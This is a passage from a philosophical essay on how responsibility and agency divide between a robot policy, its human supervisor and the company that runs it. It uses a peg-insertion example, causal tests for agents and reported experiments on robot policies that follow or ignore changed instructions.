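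If we leave the supervisor out, the boundary of the robot's agent, if there is one, stays the same before, during and after a takeover. But then we can't attribute everything the arm does to the robot. For 40 steps, the arm carried out the supervisor's action, so the robot and the supervisor both contributed to getting the peg into the socket. We also have to explain the pair's reliability by describing how a robot and a separate person affect each other, which takes longer than describing one agent with one goal.

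For the peg robot, the longer explanation is worth the extra length because it includes everything in the shorter one and also identifies who noticed the mistake. Excluding the supervisor from the robot's agent is also compatible with the idea that a tool can become part of its user. A robot arm may have become part of someone who has lived with it for years, and Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with such a thing could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

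## Acting together or using a tool

A supervisor who is not part of the robot's agent may still be acting together with the robot, as two people do when they carry a sofa, or may be using it, as a rider uses a horse. Both could also belong to a larger agent, such as the company that runs the robots. Which description applies matters most when something breaks, because someone then has to take responsibility.

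### Nyholm's argument for collaboration

Some philosophers worry that if a self-driving car or military robot harms someone, nobody will be responsible. The people involved could not fully control the machine, and blaming or punishing the machine makes no sense. This is known as a *responsibility gap*. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies that the worry depends on picturing the machine as acting alone. Applied to a self-driving car, the argument runs as follows:

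1. The car pursues a destination using a model of its surroundings, and obeys traffic rules on the way. It is therefore an agent, at least on the road.
2. Somebody can always stop the car, take over or change its software, so its agency is "supervised and deferential".
3. The car cannot discuss its reasons or respond to criticism, so it is not a responsible agent.
4. An agent that works under supervision towards a goal its supervisor has set is collaborating with the supervisor, even if it does most of the work.
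5. People set the car's goals. Passengers choose the destination, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely it must drive.
6. The car is therefore collaborating with people, who are in charge.
7. In such a collaboration, the people who start, supervise and manage the work are responsible for it.

Nyholm supports the fourth step with two examples involving a child. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting individually. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks the results, the raking is collaborative. For the last step, Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible.

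Parts of this argument apply to the peg robot. People set its task, a supervisor can stop it, and it cannot defend what it does. It remains doubtful that the frozen policy pursues a goal.

"Deferential" also fits the policy less well than it seems to, because the policy keeps outputting actions during a takeover. The robot follows the operator's commands instead only because engineers built in a switch.

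### The case for calling the robot an instrument

Critics of Nyholm accept that such machines have supervised agency, but deny that this makes them collaborators, because people who do something together share an intention and a machine can do its job without sharing one. For example, a car can drive a passenger to their home address without intending that the two of them get there together.

The test depends on what a shared intention is. On the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, people who act together commit themselves to doing their parts and owe this to each other, which rules out anything that cannot have obligations. Michael Bratman's account is easier for a machine to meet. Two people intend to move a sofa together if:

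1. Each intends that the two of them move the sofa.
2. Each intends that they do so because they both have this intention, and by means of plans that fit together. If one wants to use the door and the other the window, they have to settle on one.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

A supervisor could meet the first condition by intending that "we" get the peg into the socket, but the peg policy could not, because its inputs contain no information that there is a supervisor. It also fails the other conditions, because it has no intention about what the two of them do.

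Nyholm has in mind collaborations where someone is in charge, and Scott Shapiro has extended Bratman's account to cover these. On his account, the subordinate must intend to adopt the superior's orders and adjust their own plans to them. In a weaker version, the participants need only accept a shared plan. The peg policy meets neither condition, since it doesn't adopt orders or accept plans.

Some philosophers have proposed still weaker conditions with young children in mind. Roughly, each party must act towards the same outcome and expect the other to do so too. The policy has no expectations about the supervisor. If we dropped that requirement and asked only that each party respond to what the other has done, the policy might qualify, because it responds to where the supervisor leaves the peg. But a thermostat that turns off the heating and a person who opens a window would then also be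 cooling the room together, so this standard is too weak to help us decide who is responsible.

The result could be different for another robot. Javdani and colleagues' assistance method at least estimates what the operator wants and chooses its movements accordingly. A robot that also tracked the supervisor's plan, fitted its movements to that plan and warned the supervisor when it could not do so would come much closer to Shapiro's conditions.

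The critics conclude that people use current machines as instruments. A machine used this way can still be an agent, since people also use horses for transport and dogs to find drugs. It also need not become part of its user, the way some say a cane does.

Familiar rules cover such cases. A guard dog's trainer must train it well enough for the job and warn the buyer of any danger, and its handler must keep it from hurting bystanders. The critics add that exposing a bystander to a 5% risk of injury is morally the same whether someone does it with a dog or an unpredictable machine. The instrument model therefore lets us assign responsibility without first settling whether the policy is an agent, which is a considerable advantage with the peg policy because its agency is so doubtful.

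### Could the company be the agent?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has motivations that specify how things should be, and can act to change its surroundings when the two do not match. A company that runs robots can meet all three conditions. Its inspection records show how many pegs break, its targets set how many may break, and its procedures require someone to adjust the robots when too many break.

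A group's judgement can also differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three reviewers at the company have to decide whether control should return to the policy as soon as the supervisor lets go. They agree that this is safe only if supervisors leave the peg straight and the policy presses gently.

| | Do supervisors leave the peg straight? | Does the policy press gently? | Is immediate return safe? |
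|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's three reviewers vote on each of the two reasons and the company draws its conclusion from the results, it will approve immediate return, even though two of the reviewers think this is unsafe. The approval is the company's judgement, and we can't find it by counting the reviewers' opinions on the conclusion.

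The robot and its supervisor have no comparable way of reaching a judgement. When the policy outputs "press down" and the supervisor chooses "lift", no process combines the two into a joint judgement. The pair's goal is just the supervisor's, so calling the pair a group agent adds nothing to the description.

The company is a better candidate. It can employ the supervisor and own the robot, and it remains the same company if another supervisor takes over halfway through a rescue. The robot can play a part in what the company does without being an agent, just as the company's inspection records can.

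List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups can be responsible for their actions over and above their members. List and Pettit hold that a responsible agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options and control which one it takes. The company meets these conditions when it decides how control returns after a takeover. The peg policy does not meet them because it cannot judge whether an action is right. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) tentatively argues that some AI systems, like corporations, might qualify as responsible agents, but only under certain conditions.

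### A snapped peg

Suppose a supervisor frees the peg, starts it into the socket and lets go after step 160, leaving it slightly tilted. The policy presses down, the peg jams, and the policy keeps pressing. At 30 steps a second, the peg snaps at step 220, two seconds after the supervisor lets go. The attempt has by then run longer than usual.

| Model | Who broke the peg? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|
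| Collaboration | The robot, acting with the people in charge of it | The people who started, supervised and managed the work |
| Instrument | The policy, if it is an agent. Otherwise, a machine that people were using | Anyone who failed to take reasonable care, or nobody if everyone took it |
| Group agent | The company, by means of its robot | The company, and perhaps some of its members as well |

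Under all three models, we need further facts to identify the people responsible. If the company had told supervisors to check that the peg was straight and this one did not bother, the supervisor bears much of the responsibility. If tests had shown that the policy presses too hard after a takeover and the engineers released it anyway, the engineers bear more of it. If the peg had a crack that no reasonable inspection would have found, we can call the breakage an accident under the instrument model.

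The collaboration model gives less definite guidance here than Nyholm's examples suggest. In one, a passenger supervises the car and is responsible for how it drives. In another, the makers monitor the car and update its software, so they are mainly responsible. The peg robot has both a supervisor and engineers who update it.

The models differ more on who acted. For this frozen policy, the instrument model is the most convincing account of the two seconds before the peg snapped, because it does not require the policy to have had an intention, and there is no evidence that it had one. The instrument model is also compatible with the group model. A company can use a robot as an instrument, and the decision to return control immediately can be the company's even though the supervisor let go.

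### Several people without a shared plan

The company in this example owns the robot, trains the policy and employs the supervisor. In another case, a factory might own the robot, a startup might train the policy, and a contractor in another country might supply the supervisor. None of them would need to know much about the others' plans.

Nyholm acknowledges this difficulty with the example of a car owner who chooses the destination while the manufacturer determines how the car drives. The car is collaborating with both, but they may not be collaborating with each other. Nyholm does not try to settle who is most responsible, and instead suggests questions to ask. For the snapped peg, they have different answers:

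- **Who was supervising the robot?** The contractor's supervisor.
- **Who could stop it or take over?** The supervisor, and perhaps a factory worker near the emergency stop button.
- **Whose preferences did its movements follow?** Those of the operators who recorded the demonstrations and the engineers who selected them.
- **Who could observe it best?** Possibly the factory worker, if the supervisor was watching by video.
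- **Who understood how it worked?** The startup's engineers.

Critics of the collaboration model point out that these questions also arise after an accident with a tool. Others object that a responsibility gap can remain even after we have identified everyone involved. Each person may have made only a small and reasonable contribution, and their shares of the blame may add up to less than the harm warrants.

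Group agency does not close this gap. The factory, the startup and the contractor may each be a group agent, but the three together have no common procedure for forming judgements and acting on them. They could sign a contract stating who will pay for breakages. List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or an agreement transfers liability for what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on this proposal, objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous. It also argues that a transfer agreement can plausibly fill a gap only if an independent reason to hold the group responsible already exists.

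Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, draw a more radical conclusion from healthcare. They argue that people and machines there depend on each other so closely that responsibility arises from the relations between them and cannot be attributed to separate actors, human or digital. This is a good reason to examine the whole arrangement, including the contract that put the supervisor in another country. But the factory still needs to know whether to ask the startup for a gentler policy or the contractor for better training.

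### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, blame may fall on the person closest to it, even if they had limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this person after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the plane's nose, although recovering from the stall required lowering it. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion more than on the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

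Elish also finds a structural cause in the certification rules. Under these rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the plane crashes after that, only the pilot can have failed under the rules. But research on automation shows that people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last moment, and that their skills fade when a machine does most of the work.

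The same thing can happen to people who supervise robots. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The car's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and its built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

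Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer took the blame instead of the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the software error. The technicians also could not tell that anything was wrong unless a patient reported pain. Elish selected these cases to explain an idea, so they do not show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere.

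The supervisor of the peg robot could easily be blamed in this way, because they were the last person to touch the controls before the peg snapped. Yet they may have had no real chance to prevent it. Because the video link had a total delay of one second, the supervisor could have stopped the robot in time only by reacting to something visible in the first second after letting go. If the peg looked fine until then, the fact that they were watching is a poor reason to blame them.

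A log of proposed and executed actions would show that the policy supplied every command after step 160, but not whether the company had given the supervisor enough time and information to intervene.

### How bystanders judge who is acting

Bystanders do not have the log showing who is controlling a robot. Li, Dendo and colleagues (2026), in *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?*, tested whether people can tell by watching it. They recorded eight clips, about 5 to 40 seconds long, of a humanoid robot having conversations and doing simple tasks. In some, a human operator controlled its speech, face and gestures, and in others AI did. The robot had the same face and voice throughout.

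Fifty people rated each clip from −10 (AI) to 10 (human). The average ratings for the two kinds of clip differed by only 0.34 points, and a statistical test indicated that the true difference was less than 2 points. Viewers said they looked for natural speech, good timing and gestures that matched the words, but these cues evidently did not help them much. The clips were short, though, and viewers could not interact with the robot, so longer contact might reveal more.

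In an experiment with Toyota's Human Support Robot, what people believed about the controls affected their impressions. Yamamoto, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator*, had 36 people ask the robot to fetch a pen three times. They told participants that the robot was remote-controlled on one run, autonomous on another and a mixture of both on the third. In fact, the robot always drove itself, and an operator always marked the pen it should grasp. In the "remote" run, the operator pretended to drive. In the "autonomous" run, the researchers hid the operator's part. Participants then ranked the runs from 1 (best) to 3:

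| Average rank | Remote | Autonomous | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity for the robot | 2.44 | 1.47 | 2.08 |
| Intelligence of the robot | 2.44 | 1.53 | 2.03 |
| Sense of security | 1.75 | 2.47 | 1.83 |

People thought the robot was most intelligent when they did not know that a person was helping it, and felt safer when they knew about the operator. Text messages may have contributed to this, because people exchanged them only with the operator in the "remote" run, only with the robot in the "autonomous" run, and with both in the mixed run.

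The way a robot presents itself can also affect whom people blame. In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had some participants meet a single robot with two personas that had different voices, Ping, who seemed to control the head and base, and Pong, who seemed to control the arm. Others met two personas who shared the whole body, or only one persona. The robot made deliberate mistakes, such as sweeping a participant's blocks off the table. When control seemed to be divided, participants could blame the persona in charge of the arm. There were only 12 people in each group, and neither persona was a human operator. But if people will divide blame between two voices in one machine, a company could influence who gets blamed by choosing how its robot presents itself.

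People's judgements can also change within moments. *When a Robot Comes to Life* (Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik, 2022) analysed one minute of video of a Swedish family with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot. When Cozmo said a visitor's name, he turned and said hello to it. At other points in that minute, the family treated the robot as acting jointly with a person, and as an object to inspect.

The evidence on blame is mixed. In the stories used in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second independently decided to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the hacker more than the party that gave the instruction, whether the hacker was a human or an AI. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people blamed a robot almost as much as its human partner when the robot seemed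 autonomous, and about as much as environmental factors when it did not. But the same paper cites another experiment in which people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency.

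## Testing whose goals the behaviour serves

Bystanders often cannot tell whether a person is controlling a robot. Someone with a log of the proposed and executed actions can tell, but still has to work out what the actions were for. If the robot puts a peg in a socket, the policy may have been pursuing that goal, or it may have been repeating movements that served the goals of the people who trained it.

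### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Researchers call the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the answer is never unique, even if the agent always does what is best for its reward:

- A constant reward fits any behaviour, because no choice is then better than another.
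- Doubling a reward, or adding the same amount to it everywhere, changes no choices.
- Two quite different rewards can favour the same behaviour in the situations an observer happens to see.

Suppose a robot faces a red socket on the left and a blue one on the right, and always puts the peg in the red one. Its reward could be for "red" or for "left", and an experimenter can find out which by swapping the sockets. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can set up any environment needs only a small number of experiments to settle this kind of question. No number of experiments rules out a constant reward, which amounts to having no goal. Amin and Singh set that possibility aside, but someone asking whether a policy has a goal at all cannot ignore it.

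The difficulty grows if the agent may be making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns. One is the reward *R*. The other is a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward into a policy *π* and includes all the agent's skills, biases and blind spots:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

For any policy and any reward, there is some planner that connects them. The peg policy, which keeps pressing down when the peg is on the rim, could come from any of these pairs:

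| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| The peg is in the socket | Competent, except when the peg is on the rim |
| The peg stays out of the socket | The same planner in reverse, so that it pursues the opposite of its reward |
| Each movement the policy makes, for its own sake | Always takes the action with the most immediate reward |
| Nothing | Produces the same movements whatever the reward is |

All four pairs predict the same movements in every situation, so watching the policy in more places does not help to choose between them. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last two pairs are among the simplest possible, and that the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one. The choice requires what they call normative assumptions, about what the agent might want or how it tends to go wrong. People share many such assumptions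 about each other, and often agree on when someone has made a mistake. It is less clear which assumptions suit a neural network.

When a human supervisor can correct a robot, the same behaviour could come from either of them. An observer who sees only the arm lift the peg off the rim might conclude that the robot noticed its mistake and wants the peg in the socket, when it was the supervisor who noticed the mistake and who wants the peg there.

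*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, in a simple class of control problems, the policies of two agents can determine a reward up to a constant when one agent's policy cannot. But the proof assumes that both agents have the same reward, which is in doubt for a robot and its supervisor.

### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experiment instead of searching for the best-fitting reward. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would choose other prices if its customers became more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

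Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

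Changing either probability can change the better choice:

| *p* (no slip) | *q* (cheese on right) | Chance if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |

The model has ordinary variables for what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on the other variables. The mechanism variable is *p* for the position, *q* for getting the cheese and the mouse's decision rule for the choice. The experimenter changes one mechanism variable and holds the others fixed. If the decision rule changes in response, the experimenter draws an arrow, called an *edge*, from that mechanism variable to the decision rule. Here there are edges from both *p* and *q*.

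These edges do not yet distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. An edge is *terminal* if it passes two checks. For the edge from *q*, these are:

1. The mouse still responds to *q* when getting the cheese has no further effects. It does, so it values the cheese for its own sake.
2. The mouse stops responding to *q* when its choice has no effects. It does stop, because nothing it does would then help it get the cheese.

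The edge from *p* fails the first check. The mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese, so if its position no longer affected its chance of getting the cheese, it would have no reason to care how slippery the ice was. The algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal edge leads to its mechanism, and as a utility (something an agent pursues) if one leads away from it.

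The mouse must be able to find out about the change, for instance over many trials. Moving the cheese once while the mouse wasn't looking would prove nothing. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes, which is one reason Abel and colleagues call agency frame-dependent.

The test still requires assumptions. Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly identifies decisions and utilities if, among other things, agents choose optimally and never switch between equally good rules without a reason. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They rule out a mouse that has no goal but happens to change direction whenever the cheese moves.

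### The verdict on frozen policies

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat passes if we count its design process as part of the system.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. A trained policy generally isn't an agent, because once frozen it doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change. The policy together with its training process is an agent, because training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. Butlin also traces goal-directedness to training, but counts a frozen policy itself as an agent if it learned from the consequences of its outputs.

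To apply the test to the peg, suppose the table has two identical sockets, A and B. Only A counted as success when the policy learned the task, and the factory now decides that only B counts. The table shows what each system would probably do:

| System | Policy's choice | Where the peg ends up | What adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | A | A | Nothing |
| Frozen policy with a supervisor who knows | A | B | The supervisor |
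| Policy retrained by HG-DAgger, supervisors know | B, after retraining | B | The supervisors, and then the policy that copies them |
| Policy retrained by HG-DAgger, supervisors do not know | A | A | Nothing |
| Policy retrained by HIL-SERL on a new reward | B, if the robot reaches B often enough in training | B | The learning process |

It is fair to fail the frozen policy even though nobody has told it about the change. A person who had not been told would also use A at first, but after a hundred rejected pegs would start to wonder whether something had changed, whereas the frozen policy would put the next peg in A as before.

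With a live supervisor, the peg ends up in B, so the policy and supervisor adapt as a pair. But if the model has separate variables for the proposed action and the human action, only the rule behind the human action changes. By the test, the supervisor is then the agent, and the policy is part of the world the supervisor acts in.

HG-DAgger copies what supervisors do during takeovers, and the two HG-DAgger rows show that what the policy learns depends on the supervisors' behaviour rather than on whether the task succeeds. The copying also fails the second check for a terminal edge, because if the policy's commands stopped having any effect on the arm, the software would still fit them to the supervisors' actions for as long as engineers ran it. The training process as a whole passes only because it includes people who care which socket the peg goes into.

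HIL-SERL's learning software has a better claim. People would still have to supply new examples of success, but the software could then learn by trial and error that B earns the reward. It could also adapt this way if somebody reversed the controls. Once the new policy is frozen, though, the policy will fail the next time the factory's goal changes.

### Policies that take instructions

The peg policy has no input through which an operator could tell it to use socket B, whereas vision-language-action models accept written instructions. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a human about a change in plain language. A policy with frozen parameters that switched sockets when told to would pass the same version of the test.

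In recent experiments, policies mostly did not switch to a new object when the instruction changed. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. In simulation, four frozen policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the new one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, one policy (π0.5) picked up the original object 74.2% of the time and the new one 5.8% of the time. For another (GR00T N1.7), the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. In a smaller test in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), the instruction changed from one fruit to another, and the policy reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes.

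Jiang and colleagues could read the new instruction's target from the policies' internal activity, although it rarely controlled the arm. In many training sets, each scene appears with only one task, so a policy can learn which task to do from the images alone. A policy that *LangForce* (2026) trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version with instructions. Instructions mattered more on a set of tasks that share one layout but differ in what the robot has to do, where replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%.

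A policy can also respond to an instruction without pursuing the object it names. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six policies after swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training, even though the other object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 episodes.

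Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause by blocking each of the two routes through which words influence π0.5's movements. One route helps the policy locate the named object in the image, and the other runs directly from the words to the action. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64, so the instruction was pulling the arm towards both the object's new place and its old one. Strengthening the influence of the image route and weakening that of the direct route, without retraining, raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8%.

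These results support Kenton and colleagues' conclusion for most of the policies tested, though they suggest better training data or steering could produce exceptions. A policy that reliably followed instructions would pass when the experimenter changed the target socket and told it about the change. It could still fail if the experimenter reversed the controls, because that changes what its actions do rather than what it should achieve.

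### Policies that remember their attempts

A policy with frozen parameters can still change its behaviour if it has a memory. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), robots store recent experience in a summary vector, in temporary weights or as a raw history that the policy receives as input.

*MEM* (2026) gave a vision-language-action model a memory of recent camera images and tested it on fridges whose doors could open either way. When a pull failed, the policy with memory tried the other direction, while the one without memory tended to repeat the failed pull. This comes close to what Kenton and colleagues ask for, since the same pull has different effects on different fridges. But people had taught the policy to switch, using training data that included failed attempts followed by a human demonstration of the right way to open the door.

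Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, found a larger effect with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model that issued motion commands to a two-armed robot. Without memory, it failed all nine attempts to pick up cable ties, keys and a hex key. With a record of its earlier observations, actions and results, it succeeded in eight of nine. Over 12 tasks, memory raised its successes from 2 to 19 out of 36. The effect varied between models. On the small objects, Opus 5.5 improved from zero to four successes out of nine, while Sol 5.6 fell from one to zero.

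Zeng and colleagues do not establish which parts of the record produced the gains. A model without memory has no information about what it has just tried, so some of the improvement may come from keeping track of the task rather than from learning how its actions affect the world.

In Chen, Ding and colleagues' *Zeva* (2026), a frozen policy receives stored records of its actions and their effects. Its success rate in simulation rose from 26% on the first attempt to 73% within four. That is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems, because the second figure counts a success on any of the four attempts. Four independent attempts at 26% would already give

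1 − 0.74⁴ = 0.70

or 70%. If some tasks were much harder than others, repeated attempts without learning would give less than 70%, so the policy may still have learned something.

We would still say that the mouse adapts even if we described it as one fixed rule with its whole life as the input. So describing a policy with memory as one fixed rule applied to a longer input does not show that the policy never changes. Ryan Carey, in a comment on zac_kenton's post *Discovering Agents* (2022), wrote that the test works well when variables divide neatly into ordinary ones and mechanisms. A memory does not clearly belong to either group, because it is an input to the policy but also changes how the policy responds to the next image.

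The verdict on frozen policies therefore fits the peg policy, which has no memory, but not every policy with frozen parameters. A policy passes at least a limited version of the test if it finds out during an episode that its actions have unusual effects and changes its method to get the same result. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton and colleagues' definition and call this kind of adaptation "contextual". They distinguish freedom to choose the means to a given goal from the ability to set one's own goals. The fridge policy has a little of the first, and the experiment gives no evidence of the second.

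### When human and robot share a goal

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a person and a robot working together. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a human and an assistant both act to maximise one shared reward. Only the human knows at the start what earns it. In a version with a peg and sockets, both players get 1 point if the peg ends up in the socket the human prefers. The robot has to work out which socket that is from what the human does.

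When Kenton and colleagues apply their algorithm to an assistance game, it assigns every decision to a single agent, because it groups decisions by the utility they serve and the human's and the robot's decisions serve the same one. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect. Their proof that the algorithm works assumes that decisions connected by a utility belong to one agent, which is false in assistance games. They think the edges between the mechanism variables are right and the grouping causes the mistake.

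The strongest reason to agree with them is that the human and the robot know different things. If the human's preference changes from A to B, the human can act on it immediately, but the robot can respond only after seeing the human do something, and it may guess wrong. In an example from *AvE* (2020), the human wants goal C and the robot infers goal B. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much reward a pair loses compared with the best joint policy, which matches both players' actions to what only the human can observe. A single agent that knew its own preferences would have no such loss.

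*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the human's best strategy depends on what the robot believes, while the robot's beliefs depend on how it expects the human to act. A single agent that remembers its earlier decisions and what it knew at the time avoids this circularity, because it can work out its best rules one after another. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition of this kind might allow a later version of the algorithm to separate the players.

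The test would not separate every human-robot pair. If the robot had learned the human's preferences completely and both saw the same things, any change in what counts as success would affect them in the same way. If they also coordinated perfectly, the test could not distinguish two agents with one goal from one agent with two bodies. We would need other evidence to count them as two, such as the human being able to leave without the robot.

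Kenton and colleagues are right to call the merger an error, because two people with the same goal are still two agents. The merger also shows a limit of the test, which can identify the decisions that serve the same goal but not how many agents make them. The peg robot and its supervisor do not raise this problem, because the frozen policy does not adjust to what the supervisor wants. Modelling the pair as an assistance game would assume the shared goal that the experiment was supposed to find.

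### Withdrawing the human

A simpler test is to remove the supervisor and change nothing else. If the robot still inserts the peg, it did not need the supervisor's commands to do so. Unaided success rates measure how often this happens. The people who trained the policy still influence it through their data, as does anyone who wrote its instruction, so the test identifies what produces the movements but not where the goal came from.

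A policy can also succeed without human help by repeating a fixed movement. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a simulated robot that picked up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still went to the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. With the bottle in place, the policy's successes had looked just like the pursuit of a goal.

Failure is no easier to interpret. Someone who cannot reach the top shelf without help may still want the jar on it. Similarly, a policy could have a goal but lack the skill to achieve it, or could have learned to rely on being rescued.

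### Setting the human against the policy

When the supervisor and the policy both steer towards hole A, a peg that ends up in A could serve either one's goal. The experimenter can separate the two goals by asking the supervisor to aim for hole B while the policy, trained on A, keeps running.

The policy's proposed actions are more informative here than the peg's final position, because in most systems a takeover gives the supervisor full control. If the policy keeps proposing ways back to A wherever the supervisor moves the arm, the supervisor's current aim cannot explain those proposals. If it proposes "press down" as soon as the peg is over B, it is probably just responding to a peg above a hole. The frozen peg policy would probably do this, since in the original episode it pushed in the peg that the supervisor had started inserting.

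The experiments with changed instructions are also conflict tests, because they set the person's present request against the policy's training. The robots' behaviour often did not serve the person giving the instruction, but this does not show that the policies had the goal of getting the original object. When Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object, most policies went to its old place. Assuming that those policies repeat a familiar reach predicts their behaviour better than assuming that they want the object.

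Resistance to steering can also be misleading. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies policies that gradually turn random noise into a movement. Changing the noise has a limited effect because these policies turn most starting points into the same familiar motion. Such a policy may seem determined to do one thing, but its resistance could just result from how it generates movements.

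The policy's behaviour after the interference stops would be a better sign. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) describes a suitable setup, in which researchers inject a velocity command when the policy is not following its instruction correctly. If the policy then resumed its old movement from the new position and missed the block, it would be showing a habit, but if it found a new route to the block it had originally chosen, it would be better described as pursuing that block.

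| Test | What changes | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What the system's actions do, or what counts as success | Something in the system adapts for the sake of a result | How many agents share the goal |
| Withdrawal | Whether a human is present | The policy can produce the behaviour alone | Whether the policy is pursuing the result |
| Conflict | Which target the human aims for | The human's present aim does not explain the policy's choices | Whether the policy has a goal or a strong habit |

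### When to speak of the policy's goal

Together, the tests can justify calling a goal the policy's own. The policy should reach the result without help, from positions and by routes that its training did not cover, and change its method when the usual one stops working. If somebody pulls the arm away, the policy's proposed actions should still lead to the same result. If the socket moves, they should lead to its new position rather than the old one.

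A policy that did all this could still have the reversed goal or no goal at all, since those explanations fit any behaviour. But by Dennett's standard of usefulness, we would have good reason to credit it with the goal of getting the peg into the socket, as long as we could keep using that goal to predict what it did next. We should limit the claim to the conditions tested, because a policy that pursues this goal on one table may only repeat movements on another.

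The peg policy does not qualify. The HIL-SERL policies that grasped an object again after losing it come closer to qualifying, and so does the fridge policy, although people taught it when to switch.

A policy might learn from its supervisors to put a peg into socket A, and the supervisors might later switch their goal to socket B. If the policy still kept finding new ways to get the peg into A, that goal would be the policy's and no longer the supervisors'.
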